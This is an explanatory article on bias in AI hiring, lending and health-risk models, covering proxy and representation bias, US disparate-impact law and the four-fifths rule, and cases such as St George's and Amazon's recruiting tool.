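# Bias in AI decision systems: demographic discrimination, proxy discrimination and representation bias in hiring, lending and generative models

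## Three kinds of bias in a decision system

An AI decision system is biased when it persistently treats people of different groups differently in ways that the purpose of the decision does not justify. Employers use AI systems to rank job applicants, and lenders use them to approve and price loans. Image generators and chatbots can portray a group falsely in the pictures and text they produce, though they mostly do not make decisions about people. Much of the research concerns race and sex, but the same problems occur with age, disability, religion and national origin.

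The word "bias" covers three different faults. A system may respond to the group a person belongs to. It may have no information about the group but still treat groups differently, because it relies on something correlated with group membership, such as an address. Or it may make more mistakes about people who are rare in its data. A test that catches one of these faults can miss another.

### How the system reaches a decision

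In hiring, for example, a firm wants to know how each applicant would perform in the job but cannot, because none of them has worked there yet. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes prediction as a way to fill in this missing information from the records of similar people the firm hired before.

The system's builders first assemble those past cases. They choose a target, the quantity the model will learn to predict, such as first-year sales, whether the person stayed twelve months, or the grade a manager gave. They also choose the inputs, the facts about an applicant that the model may use. A training program then looks for the rule that best predicts the target from the inputs in the past cases. That rule gives each new applicant a score. Someone still has to set a cut-off, the score above which an applicant gets an interview.

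Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "trainer", the procedure that produces a decision rule, from the "screener", the rule itself. They argue that the screener follows mechanically from what people chose to give the trainer, which counters the common fear that a machine-learning model might do anything at all. Anyone looking for bias should therefore start with the choice of past cases, target and inputs. This approach works best when a firm builds its own model and keeps the data. It is harder to apply to ad placement and web search, where models are retrained so quickly that there may be no fixed version to inspect. It is also harder to apply when an employer asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank résumés, because the employer chose neither the chatbot's training data nor its target.

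### The three kinds

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, that the law forbids people to use in certain decisions. In US employment the main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Other statutes cover age and disability.

Demographic discrimination occurs when a system's output changes because of a person's group membership itself. The application may state the group or only signal it, as a first name often does.

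In proxy discrimination, the system does not use group membership directly, but its output still reflects membership through other inputs or through the target it is trained to predict. An address can act as a proxy where two groups tend to live in different places. If managers graded women below men for the same work, a model that accurately predicts those grades will predict lower ones for women, even if sex is left out of the data, as long as some of its inputs differ between women and men.

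Representation bias arises when a group is scarce in the training data, or when the data measure the group poorly or stereotype it. The system then makes more errors about its members or portrays them falsely. Scarcity does its harm through simple arithmetic. Training looks for the rule with the lowest average error over all the past cases. If 95% of the cases come from group A and 5% from group B, then

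average error = 0.95 × (error on A) + 0.05 × (error on B)

and a one-point improvement on A counts nineteen times as much as a one-point improvement on B. A rule that is wrong about 10% of A and 30% of B has an average error of 11%, so its headline accuracy of 89% gives almost no hint that anything is the matter.

This can happen even with good sampling. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, note that a model will probably be less reliable for a group making up 5% of the population, even if the data mirror the population exactly. Poor sampling makes the problem worse. For instance, data from smartphone apps under-represent older and poorer people, who are less likely to own a smartphone.

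Their terms are more specific than those above. They use "representation bias" only for under-sampling, "measurement bias" for inputs and targets that measure the thing of interest poorly, and "historical bias" for accurate data about an unequal world.

Distinguishing these biases has a practical purpose, which Suresh and Guttag illustrate with two invented engineers whose models both disadvantage women. The first engineer's smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague's model rates female job candidates as less suitable than male ones. He collects more records of women, but his model doesn't improve. The smile detector lacked data about women, whereas the hiring model had learned to predict human assessors' ratings, which were a poor proxy for qualification, and the new records only added more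 of those ratings. In the terms used here, the first problem is representation bias and the second is proxy discrimination through the target.

### Two legal theories and a ratio

US law has two theories of discrimination, and they do not line up neatly with the three kinds.

Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic, with or without hostility. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that an employer breaks the rule against this by preferring men because customers prefer them or because women leave sooner on average, even if the statistics are correct. That bears directly on machine learning, which consists of acting on statistical regularities. A rule that is neutral on paper also counts as disparate treatment if the employer adopted it to exclude a group, so deliberately choosing a proxy for a protected characteristic to do this counts too.

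Under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice is discriminatory if it harms one group more than another and lacks sufficient justification. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a security firm that requires new guards to run at a certain speed, which excludes more women than men. The firm's head thinks that a guard who can run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes will catch most suspects. That may be true, but a court has to decide whether the job requires that speed, and judges know little about pursuing suspects.

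The Justice Department's lawyers set out how such a claim proceeds under Title VII in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The person who sues must show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity. In the debate over AI such a substitute goes by the name of a less discriminatory alternative: another model that serves the same business purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. (The same lawyers want courts to read all of this much more narrowly, and to treat a disparity mainly as a clue to intent.)

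People usually measure the size of a disparity with the selection-rate ratio, also called the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the rate of the most favoured group. If a firm interviews 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another, the rates are 50% and 30%, and the ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

The customary threshold is four-fifths, or 0.80. Four federal agencies adopted it in 1978, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination. Under the EEOC (2024) guidelines, agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80, but not one above it, as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. However, a ratio above 0.80 can still count as evidence if the difference between groups is significant both statistically and in practice, and a ratio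 below 0.80 may not count if it rests on a handful of applicants or if a recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool from one group.

A small gap in pass rates can also fail the ratio test while a much larger one passes. Pass rates of 6% and 4% differ by only two percentage points, but their ratio is 0.67, which fails. Pass rates of 90% and 74% differ by sixteen points, but their ratio is 0.82, which passes. A firm can therefore change the result by moving its cut-off, without changing the model.

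The EEOC applied this framework to AI selection tools in its technical guidance *Title VII and AI* (2023). In December 2026 it approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The statute sets the test for disparate impact, which does not depend on the four-fifths figure, and the ratio is still a convenient way to describe a gap.

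### Three hiring screens

Suppose three firms each use an automated screen to decide which applicants get an interview, and every applicant belongs to group A or group B. The numbers that follow are invented.

Screen 1 reacts to names. A swap test can reveal this by submitting two copies of an application that differ only in the signal of group membership and comparing the decisions. Economists used this test on human recruiters long before anyone used it on software. In an experiment that Kleinberg and colleagues recount, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious résumés that were identical except for a white-sounding or an African-American-sounding name. The résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

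An experiment like that shows discrimination across many employers, but not whether a particular manager would have called a particular applicant back under another name. Asking the manager does not help much, because people often misjudge their own reasons. A stored model is easier to test, because the tester can run the same application through it again with a different name and compare the results.

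Suppose the tester submits 1,000 pairs to Screen 1. Both versions advance in 440 pairs and neither advances in 480. In 60 pairs only the version with the group A name advances, and in 20 only the version with the group B name does. The A versions therefore advance 440 + 60 = 500 times, or 50%, and the B versions 440 + 20 = 460 times, or 46%. The ratio is 0.46 / 0.50 = 0.92, which is well above four-fifths.

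The swap test still exposes the bias through the 80 pairs where the decisions differ. The two applications in each pair are identical except for the name. If names had no effect and the differences came only from random variation in the scoring, about 40 pairs should favor each group. A split as uneven as 60 to 20 would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. Suppose an auditor had only the pass rates and treated them as the results of 1,000 unrelated applicants from each group. A gap of four points or more would then occur by chance about 7% of the time, and many auditors would dismiss it. The paired test is more powerful because it removes the ordinary differences between applicants.

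Screen 2 does not read names at all. It penalises distance from the workplace, perhaps because past employees with long commutes tended to quit. It passes 60% of applicants who live near and 30% of those who live far away. In group A 20% live far away, and in group B 80% do. The pass rates come out as follows:

A: 0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 30% = 54%

B: 0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 30% = 36%

The ratio is 0.36 / 0.54 = 0.67, which fails. Swapping names would not reveal the disparity, because the screen gives the same answer under any name. Comparing similar applicants would not reveal it either if "similar" includes address, because near applicants pass at 60% in both groups and far applicants at 30% in both. The firm can truthfully say that it treats everyone at a given distance the same. This is a clear case of proxy discrimination. Whether it is also unlawful depends on the justification, including whether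 distance really predicts who quits and whether a milder penalty would work nearly as well. If the screen passed 45% of far applicants instead of 30%, the pass rates would be 57% for A and 48% for B, and the ratio would rise to 0.84.

Screen 3 uses neither names nor addresses. Its makers trained it mostly on people from group A, and it has picked up the schools, job titles and turns of phrase that mark a good candidate in that group. Half of the applicants in each group are qualified. The screen passes 90% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants from A, but 70% of qualified and 30% of unqualified applicants from B. For 1,000 applicants from each group:

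| | Qualified, passed | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, passed | Unqualified, rejected | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Group B | 350 | 150 | 150 | 350 | 500 |

Both groups pass at 50%, so the ratio of their pass rates is 1.00. A name-swap test also finds no bias. The bias shows up only in the error rates by group. The screen rejects 150 qualified people from B and 50 from A. It also passes three times as many unqualified people from B as from A, which hides the problem in the totals. Those extra passes don't help the qualified applicants who were rejected. They may also harm the group later, since interviewers will find that 90% of the A candidates they see are qualified, compared with 70% of the B candidates.

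Neither legal theory clearly covers Screen 3, which never looks at group membership and selects both groups at the same rate. It is also the hardest screen to detect in practice. The table assumes we know who was qualified, but a real firm learns that, if at all, about the people it hires, and it seldom finds out how the people it rejected would have done.

### Overlap, and what a gap can prove

The three kinds of bias can overlap in a single model. If a language model's training text stereotypes a group, the model may score résumés lower when they carry that group's names. A swap test would then show demographic discrimination that came from representation bias in the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that an unrepresentative sample can also create a spurious correlation between a group and some other trait, which looks much like the correlations left by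 a history of unequal treatment. If the few people from group B in a firm's records happened to come from one struggling branch office, a model could learn to give lower scores for other traits they shared, and those traits would become proxies for the group only because the records included so few of its members.

The remedy for one kind of bias can also conflict with the remedy for another. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a university that uses teachers' recommendation letters to predict how applicants will do. Suppose some teachers write weaker letters for students of one race. An algorithm with access to race can detect that those students go on to earn better grades than their letters suggested, and it can adjust the prediction upward. An algorithm without that access makes no such adjustment. Correcting a biased input may therefore mean letting the model use the protected characteristic,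 which the ban on disparate treatment often prevents, though Kleinberg and colleagues think the law is not entirely clear in this case.

A gap in outcomes does not by itself prove discrimination. Suppose a fourth invented screen passes exactly the qualified applicants. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67, the same as for the distance penalty in Screen 2. This gap comes from different base rates, meaning the share of each group that is qualified, and the causes may go back to schooling that ended years before anyone applied. In a passage that the Office of Legal Counsel quotes, the Supreme Court similarly says that statistical imbalances in a workforce may have a "myriad of innocent causes".

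"Innocent" there can only mean that this employer did not cause them. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that African Americans made up 15% of college-age Americans but 6% of students at top private universities, and they take this as ample evidence of serious barriers somewhere in American life. But this gap does not show that the barriers are in the admissions office, and a court needs a particular decision and a particular defendant.

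How to interpret a gap between groups also depends on an assumption that the data cannot settle. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* contrasts two such assumptions. The first is that the groups are equal in the qualities that matter, so any difference in the records must come from bad measurement or an unjust history. The second is that the records describe people accurately, so unequal results are legitimate. Two auditors with identical figures can therefore reach opposite conclusions. Direct evidence about who is qualified narrows the disagreement, but the usual evidence is a grade or rating that someone assigned earlier, and its accuracy may itself be in dispute.

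A gap between groups is still a good reason to investigate. From 1966, large US companies had to report the race and sex of their workers to the EEOC each year. Those figures usually could not prove discrimination, as NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) explains, but they were often among the first things investigators checked when they opened an inquiry. The commission voted in December 2026 to stop collecting them.

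## 1971 to 2013: laws that hide the attribute and check the outcome

Long before employers used machine learning, US law tried to control discrimination by keeping race, sex and similar traits out of decisions, and by comparing results to see whether a neutral rule excluded one group more than another. These methods are in tension because comparing groups requires recording who belongs to which.

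### A diploma requirement at a power station

The check on outcomes comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), which concerned a power station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965, Duke Power kept Black workers in Labor, one of the plant's five departments, where the top wage was lower than the lowest wage in the other four. Title VII took effect on July 2, 1965. The company dropped its racial bar that year but then required a high school diploma to transfer out of Labor. New hires in the other departments also had to pass two aptitude tests, with a pass mark that about half of all high school graduates would have missed.

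Duke Power's diploma and test requirements did not mention race. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white and 6% of Black test-takers passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. These figures give Black-to-white selection-rate ratios of 0.35 and 0.10, although neither describes Duke Power's own applicants. The justices attributed the gap to the inferior education Black workers had received in segregated schools, which made the diploma a proxy for race.

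The lower courts had found that Duke Power did not intend to discriminate, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The justices accepted that finding but ruled against the company because Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives. Duke Power had never studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted good work. A vice president testified that the company thought the requirements would improve the workforce. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the diploma rule kept doing their jobs well and earning promotions.

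The ruling let employers keep testing applicants and did not require equal results. The Supreme Court said that Title VII forbids preference for any group, "minority or majority". But a test that excluded one group more than another had to measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". The Court did not say how large the gap had to be for an employer to have to justify its test.

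### Where four-fifths came from

According to *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009), a panel of 32 professionals advising California's Fair Employment Practice Commission framed the 80% rule in 1971, and the commission published it in October 1972. The rule became federal policy in August 1978 with the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978).

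Under those guidelines, an employer whose selection procedure had no adverse impact did not need to show that the procedure predicted job performance. The ratio therefore mainly served to decide which employers had to produce evidence. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, observe that many computer scientists and practitioners trying to build fair models later used it to measure compliance with anti-discrimination law.

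The agencies usually measured the overall result of a hiring process and examined single steps only in special circumstances, some of which the EEOC guidelines list. The Supreme Court took a stricter view in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut had used a written exam to decide which employees it would consider for promotion to supervisor. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the better overall result for Black candidates did not excuse the exam, because Title VII protects the individuals whom the exam had eliminated. The same reasoning would apply to an automated screen at the start of a longer hiring process.

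### Credit, and the appeal of the scorecard

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to end discrimination against women. Lenders had commonly discounted a wife's income or refused her a credit card in her own name. Amendments in 1976 extended the law to race, color, religion, national origin, age and the receipt of public assistance.

Regulation B, which sets out the detailed rules under the Act, used both methods. It barred most lenders from asking applicants about their race, so that loan officers could not act on the answer. In 1977 it gained an "effects test", which applied the reasoning of *Griggs* to lending. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the test held lenders to the same disparate-impact standard as employers, including the search for a less harmful alternative. The drafters based the test on congressional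 committee reports. Federal regulators removed it in 2026, arguing that the Act itself contains no such test.

Lenders that followed the rule against asking about race had trouble checking whether they complied with the rule on outcomes. Companies that issued credit cards or car loans generally had no record of their applicants' race, so they could not compute a selection-rate ratio without guessing each applicant's race. Home lending was the main exception, because the regulation required home lenders to ask about race for monitoring.

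Fair, Isaac and Company, the firm behind the FICO score, began selling credit scorecards to lenders in 1958. An analyst used past loans to work out how strongly each answer on the application form predicted repayment, then gave it points accordingly. Ten years in the same job might earn 30 points, for example, and one year 10. The lender approved anyone whose total passed a cut-off.

A loan officer who disliked an applicant could find a reason to refuse, and it was hard to prove that the reason was an excuse. With a scorecard, two applicants who gave the same answers got the same score, whatever they looked like, and an examiner could read the whole rule on a sheet of paper. Regulation B let lenders who used a statistically sound scorecard assign points for age, as long as elderly applicants did not lose points for being old. Lenders who relied on judgment could consider age only in narrower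 ways.

Some evidence supported this confidence. *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) compared automated assessments of mortgage applications with those of human underwriters. The automated system predicted default more accurately and would have approved more applicants, especially from groups that lenders had served poorly. The study came from Freddie Mac, the mortgage company that ran the system and so had an interest in the result. It is still plausible that underwriters who could not measure risk well had been turning away good borrowers.

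### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s, St George's in London rejected about three-quarters of its applicants on their written forms alone. About 70% of those it interviewed received an offer, so the initial screening mattered most. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an assessor, wrote a program to do this screening. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save time and hoped to treat applicants more consistently than a changing group of assessors could.

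According to *A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial of March 5, 1988 (available online through the AI Incident Database), Franglen studied how the staff graded applications and adjusted the program until, in 1979, its scores agreed with the selection panel's 90% to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

The national application form did not ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth to classify applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". According to IEEE Spectrum, a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and women lost three points on average.

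Joe Collier, a senior lecturer there, describes in *A racist episode* (Collier, 2020) how he found out. He had written to the dean several times to ask about the handwritten number on each form but had not received a proper answer. In November 1986 he passed an open office door and saw an administrator, William Evans, using the program. He asked Evans to enter the applicant on the screen as a white man, and the score was 19. He then asked him to change the same applicant to a non-white woman, and the score rose to 37. Higher scores were worse, so the man would have been interviewed and the woman rejected.

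This was a swap test, like those researchers now run on language models. When Collier told Franglen that the program was illegal, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse." Collier wrote his account 34 years later, but the 18-point difference he reported matches the inquiry's findings of 15 points for race plus three for sex.

A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and seen nothing wrong. Evans had already raised the problem in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential. When colleagues questioned the use of names and birthplaces, Franglen assured them that these rules came from past admissions data and made little difference. Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, then reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's Race Relations Act.

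The commission published its findings in February 1988. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. If 70% of them would have received offers, as many as 42 applicants a year may have lost an offer. A minister told Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). The school scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had rejected. The commission chose not to serve a formal notice against the school.

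The bias in the medical school's program came from its target, which was the selectors' own judgment. The journal's editorial also notes that the program added no new bias. A credit scorecard is partly protected from this problem because it predicts whether people repay, not whether a loan officer would have approved them.

The school's discrimination was not obvious from its overall intake. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, but many of them had got in by another route. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, reports that 37% of the non-Caucasian entrants came through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places after exam results, compared with 11% of the Caucasian entrants. The non-Caucasian students admitted this way had the grades, but the program had kept them out of the normal process.

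No one could calculate a proper selection rate either, because nobody knew how many people from each group had applied. The commission therefore recommended asking about race on the application form, and national monitoring began in 1990.

### How human recruiters compare

The St George's program was unfair in itself, but whether software makes hiring worse depends on how fairly the people it replaces treat applicants. The best evidence of how people treat applicants comes from experiments with fictitious applications.

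*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) tested how names affect callbacks by answering more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and the researchers randomly assigned a white-sounding name to one résumé in each pair and an African-American-sounding name to the other. Résumés with white-sounding names drew callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American-sounding names 6.45%, a ratio of 0.67. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American-sounding names.

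A name like Lakisha may signal social class as well as race, so Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to check whether class explained the gap in callbacks. The records show how educated the mothers of children with each name tend to be. Names linked to less educated mothers did not reliably get fewer callbacks, so class is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it may explain part of it.

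*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports a much larger experiment. Between 2019 and 2021, the researchers sent about 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the country's largest companies, usually eight for each vacancy. Half the applications had distinctively Black names and half had distinctively white ones. Employers contacted about 25% of the white-named applicants and 23% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, or roughly 9% more contacts for the white names.

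| Experiment | White-sounding names | Black-sounding names | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 points | 0.67 |
| Kline, Rose and Walters | about 25% | about 23% | 2.1 points | about 0.92 |

The two experiments covered different employers and different kinds of jobs, so the table doesn't measure progress. The later average also hides large differences between companies. The fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women had similar contact rates overall, but only because some companies favored men and others favored women. An employer that replaces its recruiters with software may therefore have had serious discrimination before the change, or almost none.

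### What a blind model seemed to promise

By about 2013 there were good reasons to expect software to be fairer than people. Autor and Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied a retail chain whose 1,363 stores replaced managers' informal screening with a computer-scored test. Although minority applicants scored lower on average, the minority share of hiring did not measurably change, and the new hires stayed longer. This was probably because managers had already been selecting for much the same qualities, but less accurately.

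The Federal Reserve Board looked for proxies in its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Its economists built a scoring model from about 300,000 credit records, then re-estimated it in ways that kept racial differences from influencing the weights. The scores barely changed, and the Board concluded that the credit-history data in the model did not act as substitutes for race or sex, although average scores still differed widely between racial groups.

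A few computer scientists were already warning against relying on withholding traits such as race or sex from models. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, pointed out that a model can recover a hidden trait from other inputs that encode it. But the danger had looked small in the Board's model, which used a limited set of facts from credit files. Lenders and employers still usually assumed that a model that never saw race or sex would treat people fairly.

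## 2014 to 2019: how neutral data stand in for race and sex

In August 2014 Solon Barocas, who studies fairness in data analysis, and Andrew Selbst, a lawyer, posted the first draft of an essay that disputed this assumption. The published version, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), argues that an algorithm is only as good as its data, and that data about people often record earlier prejudice and exclusion. A model can reproduce those patterns even if no one intends it and the model has no rule about race or sex.

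Barocas and Selbst doubted that the law would help much. An employer accused of disparate impact can defend a practice by showing that it predicts job performance, and the purpose of data mining, the automated search for patterns in large datasets, is to find things that predict. Unless someone can show that a correlation is spurious, they wrote, Title VII "would appear to bless its use". They made their case to the EEOC in July 2015, in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015). They were less worried there about employers who deliberately look for an obscure stand-in for race, because discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little from an expensive way of hiding it.

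*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* notes that developers still usually leave race out of a model's inputs because American equality law favors formal colorblindness.

### Why leaving out the group is not enough

Suppose a firm has equal numbers of past employees from groups A and B, who did equally good work, but its managers graded everyone from group B ten points too low. Address made no difference to people's work, or to their grades within either group. The firm trains a model to predict grades, using address but not group membership as an input.

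Group B makes up 80% of the employees who live far away and 20% of those who live nearby. Grades are therefore too low by an average of 0.80 × 10 = 8 points for employees who live far away and 0.20 × 10 = 2 points for those who live nearby. If distance is the only information available, the rule that best fits the grades takes 6 points off anyone who lives far away. Since 80% of group B and 20% of group A live far away, B loses 4.8 points on average and A loses 1.2.

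Withholding group membership from the model cuts the gap from ten points to 3.6, but the model now also penalizes people from group A who have long commutes. Each further input that helps to tell A from B widens the gap again. If the inputs together identified everyone's group, the gap would return to ten points. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When a model lacks a variable that matters, the weights on correlated variables shift to compensate.

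### One telling input, or many faint ones

Some inputs nearly reveal a person's race or sex on their own. Neighborhood is the classic example. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, recall that after US laws forbade banks and insurers to discriminate by race, many refused to serve mostly Black areas, a practice known as redlining. A degree from a women's college reveals even more. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer who has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A model trained on those decisions will also mark such graduates down.

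A firm that notices an input like this can remove it. Evolv, whose software predicted which workers would quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of its best predictors. It dropped the measure because residential segregation ties distance to race. Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC that other companies kept using it.

Removing the obvious inputs leaves weaker clues to a person's group, and these can add up. If a clue such as a hobby or a shop is twice as common in group B as in group A, and the groups are the same size, a person with that clue has a 67% chance of belonging to B. A second clue of the same strength raises the chance to 80%, and a fifth raises it to 97%. This assumes that the clues are independent within each group. Real inputs overlap, so the evidence builds more slowly, but a model may have thousands of them. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas,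 2019) uses the term "redundant encodings" for group information that other inputs carry in this way. Text contains a lot of this information, and language models can respond to a dialect or the name of a neighborhood.

Amazon ran into both problems. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported the story for Reuters based on five anonymous sources who knew the project. Starting in 2014, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people built software to score job applicants from one to five stars. The team created 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained each to recognize some 50,000 terms from résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by men.

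By 2015 Amazon had realized that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs neutrally. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club. Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to those terms, but they also favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Few reviewers would recognize "executed" as a clue to a person's sex. Dastin's sources conceded that the editing could not guarantee a fair result.

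The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Dastin does not report how many women lost stars, how many stars they lost, or exactly what the models predicted. If the models predicted whom Amazon had hired, the penalty on the word "women's" probably came from past hiring decisions. If they measured how closely an applicant resembled earlier ones, the scarcity of women among those earlier applicants could have produced the penalty by itself, and representation bias would be the better explanation.

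The tool also often recommended unqualified people. Amazon shut the project down when the results looked almost random, and had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations.

### Health spending as a measure of illness

Correcting a model's inputs does not help when the outcome it is trained to predict is skewed, as it was at St George's. The clearest measurements of this problem come from American health care, where researchers could see a commercial model's inputs, its predictions and what later happened to the patients.

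Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product that did not use race. They had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients whose risk scores were above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could also enroll them.

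At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score.

The developers had chosen next year's medical spending as the target, and the score was well calibrated for it, meaning that patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, whatever their race. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so the score understated their illness relative to that of white patients. All of the patients had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of doctors, and the way doctors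 treat Black patients.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is probably too high, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which can't be known when a model makes its predictions.

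Their other experiment is closer to what a developer could do. They trained new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The second model was worse at predicting spending. Its highest-risk patients accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the first model.

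The doctors in the process corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

### What counts as a proxy

People who agree that blindness fails still disagree about which inputs are proxies. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) takes a broad view: a proxy is an input that correlates with a protected class and whose use can result in indirect discrimination. (In statistics and some older legal writing, the word covers anything that stands in for something hard to observe, as a high school diploma might for competence.)

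Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination more narrowly, as the use of an input that harms a group and is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it correlates with the protected characteristic. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* illustrates the idea with an imaginary bank that is not allowed to consider marital status. The bank's model finds that people who have changed their last name, or who have a certain number of joint accounts, default more often. Both facts are related to repayment only through divorce.

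An example from Prince and Schwarcz shows that an input can be a proxy for one trait and not for another. A life insurer's model sets higher prices for members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Members are more likely than other people to have a family history of these cancers. Membership is a proxy for genes because it would probably stop predicting claims if the model included each applicant's genetic risk. Adding each applicant's race instead would probably leave membership as predictive as before, so the higher price is not proxy discrimination by race under this definition, even though most of the customers who pay it are Black.

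The same check distinguishes two versions of the distance penalty. In the example with the biased grades, adding group membership to the model would reduce the weight on address to zero, so address is a proxy under either definition. If long commutes instead made people quit, equally in both groups, the weight on address would remain, and address would be a proxy only under the broad definition.

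The broad definition of proxy discrimination can make most of a model suspect, because almost any useful input correlates with race or sex to some degree. The narrow definition clears inputs that harm a group but predict outcomes for reasons unrelated to membership in that group. Employees can still challenge such an input as disparate impact. State insurance law generally does not recognize that theory, so a ban on proxy discrimination in insurance would cover only the inputs that fit its definition. Car and home insurers, for example, set prices partly by credit information, which costs low-income and minority customers more. Critics regard credit information as a proxy for race and income. Prince and Schwarcz reply that much of the available evidence suggests instead that credit records predict claims because they reflect how careful people are.

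The narrow definition also helps to show which remedy could work. Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three situations:

| Why the protected trait predicts the outcome | Example | Effect of better data |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the outcome | The gene for Huntington's disease, which a model could infer from visits to a support group's website | More data makes the inference sharper |
| It reflects something hard to measure | Sex and car insurance claims, because young women tend to drive more carefully | Sensors that record sudden braking could replace the proxy |
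| It reflects something easy to measure that the model lacks | Sex as a guess at height, for a job that needs tall people | Asking for applicants' height removes the need for a proxy |

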